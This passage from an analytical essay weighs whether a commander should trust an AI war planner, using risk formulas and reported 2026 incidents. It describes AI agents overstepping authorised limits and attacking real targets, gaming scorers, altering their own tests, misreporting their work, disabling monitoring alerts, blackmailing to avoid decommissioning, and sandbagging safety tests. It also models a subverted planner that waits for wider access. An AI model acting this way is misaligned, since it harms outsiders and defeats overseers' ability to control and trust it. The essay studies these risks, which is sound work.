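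q = 0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.21.

This is more than three times the earlier figure. If a single cause decided all four at once, q would be 50%.

Dependence between the failures can also lower q. A scandal over the planner's access might lead the government to hire stricter auditors. If the first failure had a 50% chance, but each of the three later ones had only a 20% chance because people were on their guard, q would be 0.5 × 0.2³, or 0.4%. The next table uses the earlier rule to show how much this matters when L is 1,000 times G.

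| How the four failures are related | q | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|
| Each failure makes the next less likely | 0.4% | About 25% |
| Independent | About 6% | About 1.6% |
| Carelessness makes all four more likely | About 21% | About 0.5% |

A sceptic can make q look as small as they like by splitting the story into more steps. Ten independent steps at 50% each give a q of about 0.1%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) multiplies many factors to reach the figure in its title, and acknowledges that this method makes a small answer nearly certain. It also warns that the calculation needs each step's probability given that the earlier steps have happened, rather than its overall probability. If nine safeguards have already failed, the chance that the tenth will fail may be far above 50%.

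A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* suggests adding a percentage point or two to its 5% estimate for scenarios that don't fit all of its premises. The commander's plan could likewise lead to a lasting loss in several ways. Five independent routes with a 2% chance each would give a q of almost 10%. The total would be lower if the routes tended to succeed together, for example because the same weak oversight allowed all of them.

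The commander's formula, r = pq, covers only subverted planners, but a loyal planner could also end up with power that nobody can take back. In Growiec and Prettner's model, an AI system that takes over with good goals can still bring disaster if humans are unable to correct it. In the earlier example, p was 2% and r was 0.1%. If a loyal planner also had a 0.1% chance of causing the lasting loss, the total risk would almost double, because the commander thinks the planner is 98% likely to be loyal.

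### What makes a loss lasting

The size of L depends on how bad the loss is and how long it lasts. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose it at one level and keep it at another. Their example is the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg ruptured five. They also stress that people often regain control after fixing what went wrong, as a driver may recover from a skid. An army that lost control of its planner for a month might suffer terribly without losing control for good.

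*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic way to get it back. Giving AI systems a great deal of authority doesn't qualify while people can still replace the systems or change the arrangement, and neither does failing to recover by a particular date. Anyone who claims a loss is permanent has to explain why every realistic way to regain influence would stay closed.

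The simplest way for people to regain control would be to switch the planner off, but they couldn't do that if copies were running on computers they didn't know about. Even if they knew where the machines were, shutting them down could do too much harm, because essential services that had come to depend on the planner might fail. Both obstacles are plausible, but people might eventually find a way around them.

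Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that people fail to recover, and they count gradual losses that involve no catastrophe. Suppose a subverted planner's plan has a 10% chance of causing a violent seizure of power, and people would recover from half of such seizures. That adds 5 percentage points to q. A further 1% chance of a gradual, permanent loss without violence would bring q to 6%.

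A secret loyalty could have effects that last just as long. Rulers have always depended on people who can desert them, and rulers eventually die. Forethought argues that a coup leader could replace even close allies with loyal AI, and stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue the leader's goals. This supports treating a person's seizure of power as a loss comparable to an AI system's. Such lasting rule requires the AI to stay loyal, though, and an AI that kept a dead ruler's goals forever would itself be a system nobody could correct.

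The possibility of recovery can greatly reduce L. Suppose humanity has a one in 10,000 chance each year of dying out for some unrelated reason. Its expected survival is then about 10,000 years, so a permanent loss of control would take away about that many years of self-government. If people instead had a 1% chance each year of regaining control, the loss would last about 99 years on average, and L would be roughly a hundred times smaller. In the earlier break-even table, that could reduce L from 1,000 to 10, where no credence justifies refusal. L wouldn't shrink if the AI system killed everyone, because nobody would be left to regain control.

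Even a permanent loss is enormous but finite if humanity's yearly chance of dying out never falls below some fixed level and there is a limit to how good any year can be, because the expected value of the future is then finite. Someone who thinks that L is infinite has to reject one of those conditions. They might argue that humans could spread to other stars and become steadily safer, so that the yearly chance of dying out falls towards zero. If it fell fast enough, the expected length of humanity's future would be infinite, and L could be infinite too.

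## Is the gain limited to one campaign, and is refusing safe?

The argument for refusing assumes that the AI's plan can win one campaign at most, and that using the staff's plan instead does no lasting harm. Both assumptions fit a limited war far from home, but they fit a war of survival poorly, because a country that loses such a war may never govern itself again. The enemy may also have an AI planner and be less hesitant to use it.

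### Wars of survival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI could make defeat more complete than it used to be. A state with *superintelligence*, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task, might wreck a rival's infrastructure in one sudden cyberattack without changing the nuclear balance. It might also overturn that balance by locating every submarine and mobile launcher, or by building a missile defence that works. The paper calls this a strategic monopoly, because the fate of every other state would then depend on the will of one.

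They compare the sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors who overwhelmed the Aztecs. The advantage might last for years or indefinitely, and AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime impossible to overthrow. For a country facing such an enemy, winning a campaign could matter as much as keeping control of AI, because its people would lose self-government if it failed at either, and would have equally little hope of regaining it. Jones's calculations showed that a lasting gain can justify a large risk of a lasting loss, so the argument for refusing can't rely on its first premise, that the gain is limited, in a war like this.

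But the comparison with the Aztecs fits superintelligence better than it fits a planner. A planner that wins campaigns can't by itself make submarines visible. Hendrycks and his co-authors also note that a state with the design for a perfect missile defence might still have to wait for its factories to build it. An enemy with a better planner would be more likely to win battles, but the planner wouldn't supply most of the weapons that could make the enemy's victory permanent.

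### The case for speed

Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the AI strategy of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, to senior leaders and commanders in a memo on 9 January 2026. Hegseth judges that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future, and he wants officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

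The memo's orders follow from this. The military must be able to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. One of seven priority projects will develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026), the whole strategy rests on the premise that the side that learns and fields new technology fastest will win.

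Hegseth doesn't define alignment, but CNAS takes him to mean AI alignment, or whether AI systems pursue the objectives people intended. On that reading, he compares the same two dangers as the commander but gives no probability for either. He is also writing about the pace of a whole department, which could be right to hurry in general and still be wrong to execute a particular plan. Buying translation software quickly, for example, carries almost none of the risk of handing a campaign to an AI planner.

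Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the Pentagon for now measuring success by how fast it adopts technology rather than by reliability or performance. That is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asks for measures of how much AI systems help missions. But none of the measures he orders would reveal a hidden objective, because a subverted planner that won its campaigns would score well on speed, use and results.

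The strategy could also make refusing more dangerous over time. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will face a funding review, so staffs will probably get less practice at planning without it. As their plans get worse, the planner's advantage grows even if the planner never improves. But another of Hegseth's orders calls for contractors to build systems from parts that other companies can replace, which should make it easier to remove a planner that people no longer trust.

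James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, makes a stronger claim about speed in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026). He expects AI to match people at every intellectual task by 2035 at the latest, and to control the decisive opening battles of future wars. Millions of drones would attack in waves, and software agents would redirect them faster than any person could follow. Lacey thinks a military will lose if it has humans approve each action, or even if they only watch and step in when necessary, because the enemy will destroy its forces the moment a human slows them down.

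Most of this concerns the fighting, where decisions take fractions of a second. The commander who must accept or refuse a campaign plan usually has hours or weeks. Lacey wants officers and AI systems to prepare the war plan together in peacetime, over thousands of simulations, and wants those officers to understand war better than any staff before them. His argument therefore supports letting machines carry out a plan much more than it supports accepting a plan that nobody has checked. It also implies that the best plans will need AI systems to control the forces, which is the access that makes q high.

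He also concedes that the losing side may refuse to give up, that both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either wins, and that the AI systems may collapse in situations their training didn't cover. In any of these cases, ordinary troops would have to finish the war. He assumes that superintelligent systems would stay aligned, so he doesn't try to show that speed would be worth the risk of misalignment.

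### Adding the danger of refusing to the formula

Let s be the chance that refusing the plan leads to a lasting loss as bad as L. Refusing then has an expected value of −sL instead of 0. The value of executing is still (1 − r)G − rL, so the commander should execute when

(1 − r)G − rL > −sL,

which rearranges to

r < (G + sL) / (G + L).

With G at 1, L at 1,000 and s at 0, the threshold for r is the same 0.1% as before. If s is 0.5%, the threshold rises to 6/1,001, or about 0.6%. When q is 5%, this increase in s raises the break-even credence from about 2% to about 12%.

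| s | Threshold for r, when L = 1,000 | Threshold for r, when L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

As L grows, the threshold approaches s, whatever the value of G. In the limit, the rule is to take the option with the lower chance of a lasting loss. Winning the campaign then matters only if it changes that chance.

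This removes much of the original argument's force. When s was zero, a commander who thought L was larger could accept only a smaller risk, and a large enough L could rule out almost any plan. With s at 0.5%, the threshold can't fall below 0.5% for any finite L, because a larger L also makes refusing worse. Defending refusal requires showing that r is higher than s, which the size of the loss doesn't establish.

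The planner's plan won't entirely remove the danger of defeat, so s should be the amount by which it reduces the chance of a lasting loss through defeat. If the staff's plan leaves a 2% chance of such a loss and the planner's plan leaves 1.5%, s is 0.5%. If a plan would save the country from permanent conquest, s already includes that benefit, so the commander shouldn't count it again in G.

### How large is s?

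Like q, s depends on several things going wrong. In the earlier example, the staff's plan had a 50% chance of success and the planner's had 80%, so refusing raises the chance of losing the campaign by 30 percentage points. Suppose that one lost campaign in 20 costs the country its independence, and that one such conquest in three is permanent. Then

s = 0.3 × 0.05 × 1/3 = 0.5%.

Now suppose the enemy is close to the capital, and a lost campaign has an even chance of ending the country's independence. This makes s 5%. With L at 1,000, the threshold for r is 5.1%, which is higher than q. Even a commander who was certain that the planner was subverted should then execute the plan, as long as a subverted planner would still deliver victory. That condition would fail if the enemy had planted a backdoor, because the plan would then lose the war.

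Most campaigns are not like this. Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982 without either country risking its existence. An American failure in Iran in 2026 would have been damaging, but it wouldn't have ended self-government in the United States. In wars like these, s is close to zero, and the original threshold of 0.1% is about right. The value of s can also differ greatly between the two sides of a war. The countries with the most to fear from refusing a plan will often be small, and they may have bought their planner from a foreign company they can't audit.

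The threshold also depends on how bad conquest is compared with a lasting loss of control to AI. Conquest usually harms one people, and it often ends. Poland disappeared from the map in 1795 and returned in 1918. If C is the size of the loss from conquest, the threshold is (G + sC)/(G + L). If L is 1,000 and C is 10, an s of 0.5% raises the threshold only from 0.100% to 0.105%, and an s of 50% raises it to 0.6%.

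A commander who cares only about their own country will see little difference between C and L, since the country loses its self-government in both. The difference is large for neutral countries, which could accept the outcome of most wars.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to take the national view. They recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which expressed the belief that losing to the other side was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who think this way about AI might accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control to avoid falling behind. When L is very large, the formula justifies accepting a 10% chance only if falling behind carries about a 10% chance of an equally bad loss. If conquest is half as bad as losing control, that chance has to be 20%.

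The risks also add up across countries. If five powers each accepted an independent 10% risk of losing control, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them would lose it. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this global Russian roulette. They would like governments to accept a risk of only about three in a million, the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test for the chance of igniting the atmosphere. If s is zero, that limit is right when the loss is about 333,000 times as large as the gain.

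### The rival's planner

The strongest reason for a high s is that the enemy may trust its own planner. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a rival with very powerful AI can dominate other states if it keeps control of the AI, and that the AI endangers everyone if the rival loses control.

But the enemy faces the same uncertainty about its own planner, and if that planner is subverted, the enemy may not get the victory it expects. The risk that the enemy's planner takes control belongs in s only if refusing makes it more likely, for instance because the enemy would win and extend its planner's reach over more territory. If the enemy's planner is equally likely to take control whatever the commander does, that risk gives no reason to prefer either option.

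Executing the plan can also increase the danger from the enemy's planner. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press, opens with an imagined war in 2030. An American AI system persuades the country's leaders that it needs control of every defence system to stop a Chinese one. Within 12 hours of the American system getting that control, the Chinese system identifies it as a near-certain threat and attacks. The two systems destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, and nobody knows which side has won. Zweibelson wants the "Free World" to win the contest for powerful AI and avoid its dangers, but in this story the attempt to win causes the disaster. The story is fiction and can't show how likely such a war is, but it does show how handing control to a planner could provoke the attack that the planner was meant to prevent.

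A commander may have options besides trusting the planner and relying on the staff. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, first with spies and hackers and, if that fails, perhaps with missile strikes on data centres. A country that could disable the enemy's planner would lower s without trusting its own. Nobody knows whether such sabotage would work in a war, and strikes on data centres could widen the fighting. Rivals could instead agree not to use planners that nobody can audit, which would lower s for both. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a promise of restraint would last, because militaries want the capabilities they would be giving up and neither side could verify what the other was doing.

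### Are claims about a race exaggerated?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, rejects the idea that countries must abandon safety rules to win a race in AI. He argues that it depends on three false assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that safety rules slow innovation, and that going faster makes a country more secure. Against the first, he cites a measured performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

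If leads disappear that quickly, a country that refuses to use a planner this year won't fall behind forever, and an enemy with a better planner won't keep its advantage for long. This is a good reply to the claim that one side could lock in a permanent advantage, but a weaker one to a commander under attack, because an enemy can win a war in less than 13 months. The 13-month gap also comes from tests of general AI systems, which may be a poor guide to who has the better war planner.

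Abiri answers the argument that democracies must build the most powerful AI before their enemies do. He points out that AI systems can leak, be copied and be modified, so the first country to build one may not keep it to itself. If the race has led that country to neglect safety, its rivals will get an unsafe system as well. He also argues that powerful AI offers no second chance, because nobody may be able to recall or repair a misaligned system once it is in use. This supports a large L, but it doesn't show that refusing is safe, since a permanently conquered country gets no second chance either.

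Part of his argument is about the people who make claims about a race. Technology companies gain from weaker rules, and psychologists have found that people tend to see situations as more competitive than they are. Officials may therefore overestimate s. But a claim can be true even if it benefits the people making it, so the commander still needs evidence about the particular enemy.

MINT Lab's literature review *AI in War and by the Military* summarises a related argument by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. He holds that the race between the United States and China to build human-level AI is largely a story promoted by Westerners, but that it could come true if belief in it leads governments to cut corners on safety and adopt military AI faster. China's public statements put more weight on modernising its economy, though such statements are weak evidence of military intentions. CNAS reports that Beijing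 sees AI as central to modern conflict, and that the Chinese military has been looking for ways to use large language models throughout its command and intelligence systems.

These replies give good reasons not to assume a high s in every war, but they don't reduce s to zero. A commander whose country faces conquest by an enemy known to be using a capable planner has evidence about s that no general argument about race claims can cancel.

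### Fifty campaigns with one planner

An army that adopts a planner will probably use it many times, so the choice may be between a policy of trusting it and a policy of refusing it. Under a policy of trust, the army gains from each campaign, and 50 such gains are no longer small compared with a loss of 1,000.

To see how the risk grows, suppose again that p is 2% and q is 5%, so one plan carries a risk of 0.1%. If each plan's risk were independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 plans would cause a lasting loss would be

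1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

But the plans all come from one planner, and it is either loyal or subverted the whole time. If it is loyal, none of its plans carries this risk. If it is subverted, the chance that at least one of the 50 causes the loss is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The overall chance is

0.02 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) ≈ 1.8%.

This figure can't rise above 2%, the chance that the planner is subverted, however many plans the commander executes. In the next table, s is zero and each campaign has a gain of 1. The expected gains are slightly below 50 because a lasting loss ends the series.

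| Over 50 plans | One shared planner | Independent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a lasting loss | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| Expected gains | 49.4 | 48.7 |
| Expected loss, when L = 1,000 | 18.5 | 48.8 |
| Net value, when L = 1,000 | +30.9 | −0.05 |
| Expected loss, when L = 10,000 | 184.6 | 487.9 |
| Net value, when L = 10,000 | −135.3 | −439.2 |

When L is 1,000, executing a single plan is very slightly worse than refusing it, yet trusting the same planner for 50 campaigns is worth about 31 victories. The difference arises because every campaign that ends without disaster is evidence of loyalty. A subverted planner would have a 92% chance of taking control during the 50 campaigns. If that hasn't happened by the end, the commander's credence that the planner is subverted should fall from 2% to about 0.16%.

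When L is 10,000, the policy is much worse than refusing. Over fifty campaigns, trusting the planner is justified only if L is below about 2,700. Over 500 campaigns, that limit would rise to about 24,500, because the gains would keep growing while the risk stayed at 2%. This is a serious objection to the argument for refusing, which compares the whole loss with the gain from only one of the plans the planner might write.

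Changing planners often could increase the risk. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, a military might never keep one model for long. If it used ten planners for five campaigns each, and each planner had an independent 2% chance of being subverted, the chance of a lasting loss would be about 4.4%. If the planners had similar training, they would be more likely to be all loyal or all subverted, and the chance would be closer to 1.8%.

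### A planner that waits

These calculations assume that q is 5% for every plan, as if a subverted planner made an attempt each time. A planner that could think about its position would have no reason to do this, because a failed attempt might expose it and waiting could give it wider access.

Suppose a subverted planner writes 49 harmless plans, for which q is zero. By the fiftieth campaign, the army has connected most of its forces to the planner, and q is 90%. Like the wargames in the earlier example, the 49 victories are no evidence of loyalty, so the credence that the planner is subverted should still be 2%. The risk of the fiftieth plan is therefore 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8%, and with L at 1,000, the expected value of executing it is about −17. A commander who had assumed a constant q of 5% would by then have lowered the credence to less than 0.2% and estimated the plan's risk at less than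 one in 10,000. The actual risk is more than 200 times that estimate.

There is some evidence that harmful behaviour can stay hidden in this way. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained *sleeper agents*, models with a backdoor. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training, including training meant to provoke and remove it. But the researchers had planted the behaviour, and the models were responding to a fixed cue. A patient planner would instead have to judge when an attempt was most likely to succeed.

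If a subverted planner gets only one attempt, the risk over the whole series is p times the highest q of any plan. This can make a policy of trust better or worse than it appears in the table. If the army never lets q rise above 5%, the total risk for all 50 plans is only 0.1%. The expected loss is then 1 when L is 1,000 and 10 when L is 10,000. Both are smaller than the gains of almost 50. If q reaches 90% even once, the total risk is 1.8%, and the policy is worth about −130 when L is 10,000. So the value of trusting a planner for years depends heavily on whether the army can keep refusing the planner wider access while the victories continue.

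That limit is most likely to fail in a war of survival. If s is 5% and L is 1,000, the formula allows any r below 5.1%. A commander with a credence of 2% can't face an r above 2%, so under the formula the commander should grant whatever access the plan requires. A patient planner could wait for such a war, or use its influence to bring one closer, much as the AI systems in *AI 2027* play on each government's fear of the other. The commander would then be right that refusing was dangerous, partly because of what the planner had done.

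## How likely is it that the planner has hidden objectives?

In most of the calculations so far, p, the commander's credence that the planner is subverted, is 2%. No public evidence establishes that figure, because nobody has examined a superhuman planner. The closest evidence comes from the AI models that companies now test and sell. The argument for refusing mainly concerns a planner with a hidden long-term goal, but most known misbehaviour instead consists of models exceeding their authority in order to finish a task or deceiving the people they work for.

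### Exceeding authority

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set seven AI models a hacking challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. The models worked as *agents*, choosing and carrying out many steps without a person's approval. AISI had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most that the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the human reviewer to accept it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

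Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, overstepping in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models never overstepped. The 21% is not good evidence of a stable rate, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind.

The set-up explains some of this. The task was hard, nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and a faulty prompt led some of them to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the right instructions. AISI couldn't tell at first whether the agents thought their targets were part of the simulation.

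The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes a follow-up experiment in which researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of the episode and repeatedly edited it to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. It would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out. It also mistook real people for simulated ones, but never the reverse, which AISI calls motivated reasoning. The experiment gives some support to Hill and Blair's doubts about AI explanations, because the model's stated reasons were a poor guide to what it did next.

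In a much larger incident earlier that month, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what researchers from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

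Most of the agents in the attack were trying to get a passing score. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the permitted way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in learning about the scorer or reaching it, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI model that sorted these motives, had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely.

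A passing score is a small goal that ends with the task, yet 66 of the 100 agents also showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. A planner that couldn't win a campaign by permitted means might seek access in the same way, even if it had no ambition beyond the campaign.

The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026) attributes such incidents to bad training and finds no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control. It argues that companies get models that cheat and flatter because they reward them for user approval, completed tasks and test scores. This explanation fits the Hugging Face attack better than machine ambition does. It is less reassuring about planners, because training a planner to score well in simulated wars relies on the same kind of reward.

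### Deceiving users

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the 44 involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase the record. However, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says Its Agents Weakened System That Flags AI Misbehavior* reports that OpenAI found its agents had weakened and turned off alerts in an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks, and that the company had no satisfying explanation.

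Models also deceive in work unrelated to hacking. CNAS describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5 on conversations that resembled real use. The model sometimes told users things that its written reasoning contradicted, made up facts and citations, and claimed to have done things it hadn't. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered the tests of its own code so that it seemed to have succeeded. The six cases in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Cases Involving Deception* include invented data and the uploading of files without the user's consent.

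In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, partly because the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and that it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI plans to find the cause and then reward correct behaviour in further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

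The tests succeeded in stopping a release here, but it is harder to judge whether the remedy worked, because training that rewards good behaviour can produce a model that behaves well only in situations the trainers check. CNAS describes an Anthropic study of models that had learned to cheat for rewards. After standard safety training, the models seemed aligned on prompts like those in the training but stayed misaligned on other tasks.

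Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports later figures from the security company Gray Swan on how often models raise their scores without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so least often, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Again, OpenAI may have fixed the fault, or the newer model may be better at recognising a test. The spread still suggests that a commander's p should depend heavily on which company's model the planner uses.

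### Concealed long-term goals

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face attack came later, but Wijk and colleagues attribute it mainly to the scorer, so it doesn't clearly change that finding. Models have deceived people and exceeded their authority during real work, but the evidence for concealed long-term goals still comes from staged tests and from models in which researchers planted the behaviour.

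CNAS describes a staged Anthropic experiment from June 2025 that gave models access to a simulated company's email. In one scenario, a model learned that it would be decommissioned and that an executive was having an affair. Leading models regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and the researchers acknowledged that real work would seldom present so many cues to misbehave at once. The experiment shows that models can act to preserve themselves when a situation prompts it, but it doesn't show that they carry this goal from one task to the next.

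GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows a weaker sign of hidden objectives. *Misaligned!*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the testing company Apollo Research, which found the model reasoning, unprompted, about how its present actions might become training data and shape its later behaviour. Apollo detected this in one or two of every thousand runs. A model would need to reason this way to protect a hidden goal from training, but a model with a harmless goal, or no goal, could also reason this way.

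The lack of a confirmed case outside staged tests is only moderately reassuring. Suppose 10% of advanced models had hidden goals. A perfect inspection of 30 unrelated models would find none only about 4% of the time, so a clean result would be strong evidence that the true share was lower. But an inspection that could detect only a quarter of such models would find none about 47% of the time, so a clean result would be much weaker evidence.

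Developers' own assessments are more favourable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company had judged its model Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk, and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes a qualification that the risk is higher than for models released before Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. A commander can't turn such a rating into a value of p, because risk depends on a model's capabilities as well as its goals.

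Some of the reassurance also depends on the models' weaknesses. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the model has no dangerous coherent misaligned goals and couldn't have undermined the assessment that looked for them. Part of its argument is that the model was unreliable on complex tasks. METR similarly found agents weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. An army would buy a planner for those skills, so a superhuman planner couldn't be cleared on the same grounds.

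METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an outside assessment, went further than the developers' ratings. It examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR had access to the models' raw reasoning. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small *rogue deployments*, groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The companies could withdraw silently and redact what they had shared, and METR admits to leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. If these conditions biased the report, they probably made it too mild.

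CNAS gives reasons to expect a higher p in military use. War produces situations that training didn't cover, and enemies will try to create more of them. Armed forces also need AI that keeps secrets and deceives on command, and developers would have to teach this without making the model secretive or deceptive toward its own side. Stories about military AI turning on its operators are common in training data, and there is some evidence that such stories influence models. CNAS doesn't measure how much any of these factors matters.

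What counts as subversion can change p more than any of these factors. A planner that pursues a high score instead of its commander's victory already serves another objective, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that this fault is common. It's also less likely to end in a lasting loss. Suppose the commander gives a 30% credence to score-seeking, with a 0.1% chance that it leads to the loss, and 1% to a concealed long-term goal, with a 5% chance. Then

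r = 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0008,

or 0.08%. A commander who took the 30% from one kind of subversion and the 5% from the other would get 1.5%, almost 20 times too much.

### What a passed test is worth

Tests of loyalty have, in a milder form, the same weakness as a record of wargame victories, because subverted planners can pass them too. Let a be the chance that a subverted planner passes a test and b the chance that a loyal one does. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives a credence of

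pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose that p starts at 10%, and that 95% of loyal planners and 80% of subverted ones pass. A pass then lowers p to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.855), or about 8.6%. In the table, the pass rate for loyal planners stays at 95% and the rate for subverted ones varies.

| Subverted planners that pass | Credence after a pass | Credence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 30.8% |
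| 25% | 2.8% | 62.5% |

Failing a test changes the estimated probability that the planner has hidden objectives much more than passing one does. The poor results that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra were therefore stronger evidence than good results on the same tests would have been.

A test that looks strong can become weak if the planner recognises it. In some of Anthropic's evaluations, CNAS reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under test, against less than 10% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more. Take a test that only 25% of unsuspecting subverted planners would pass, and suppose that a subverted planner recognises it 80% of the time and then passes as often as a loyal one. Its overall chance of passing is

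0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.81.

If the planner passes the test, the commander's credence that it has hidden objectives now falls from 10% to about 8.7%. It would have fallen to 2.8% if planners did not suspect they were being tested.

More tests help only if one can catch a planner that another misses. Five independent tests of the 80% kind would lower a 10% probability of hidden objectives to about 4.5%. But if a planner that sees through one test sees through all five, the last four provide no further evidence.

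The most useful tests are hard for a subverted planner to prepare for. METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so people or programs can check that reasoning for deceit. A METR researcher playing a misbehaving model inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. CNAS warns that training models not to write down bad intentions may only hide the problem. An army that rejects any planner with suspicious reasoning gives its supplier a motive to train models this way. CNAS also recommends that buyers learn how a developer trained the model, because a planner that adapts its answers to an examiner still can't change how it was trained.

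### Agreement among several planners

Hill and Blair's check by consensus is a test of this kind, and its value depends on how the planners could have gone wrong. Suppose a commander has several planners that agree on a plan 60% of the time when all are loyal. If an enemy has tampered with the planner that wrote the plan, the others agree with it only 5% of the time. If the commander's credence in tampering was 10%, agreement lowers it to about 0.9%.

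If the planners had instead all acquired the same hidden objective from shared training data, they would agree as often as loyal planners do, so their agreement would leave the commander's credence in a hidden objective at 10%. If the commander splits that 10% evenly between tampering and shared training, agreement lowers it to about 5.7%. Adding more planners with the same training can't lower it below about 5.3%, because their agreement is evidence only against tampering.

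A consensus check assumes that the planners work separately. OpenAI had also intended the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack to work separately, but according to Wijk and colleagues, they found each other and often helped one another in ways that hindered their own tasks. Some took part in experiments that would probably make them fail. The investigators note that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which could explain this behavior. Several planners on one military network might likewise reach agreement by communicating, and the commander would mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

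### Are such probabilities too unreliable to use?

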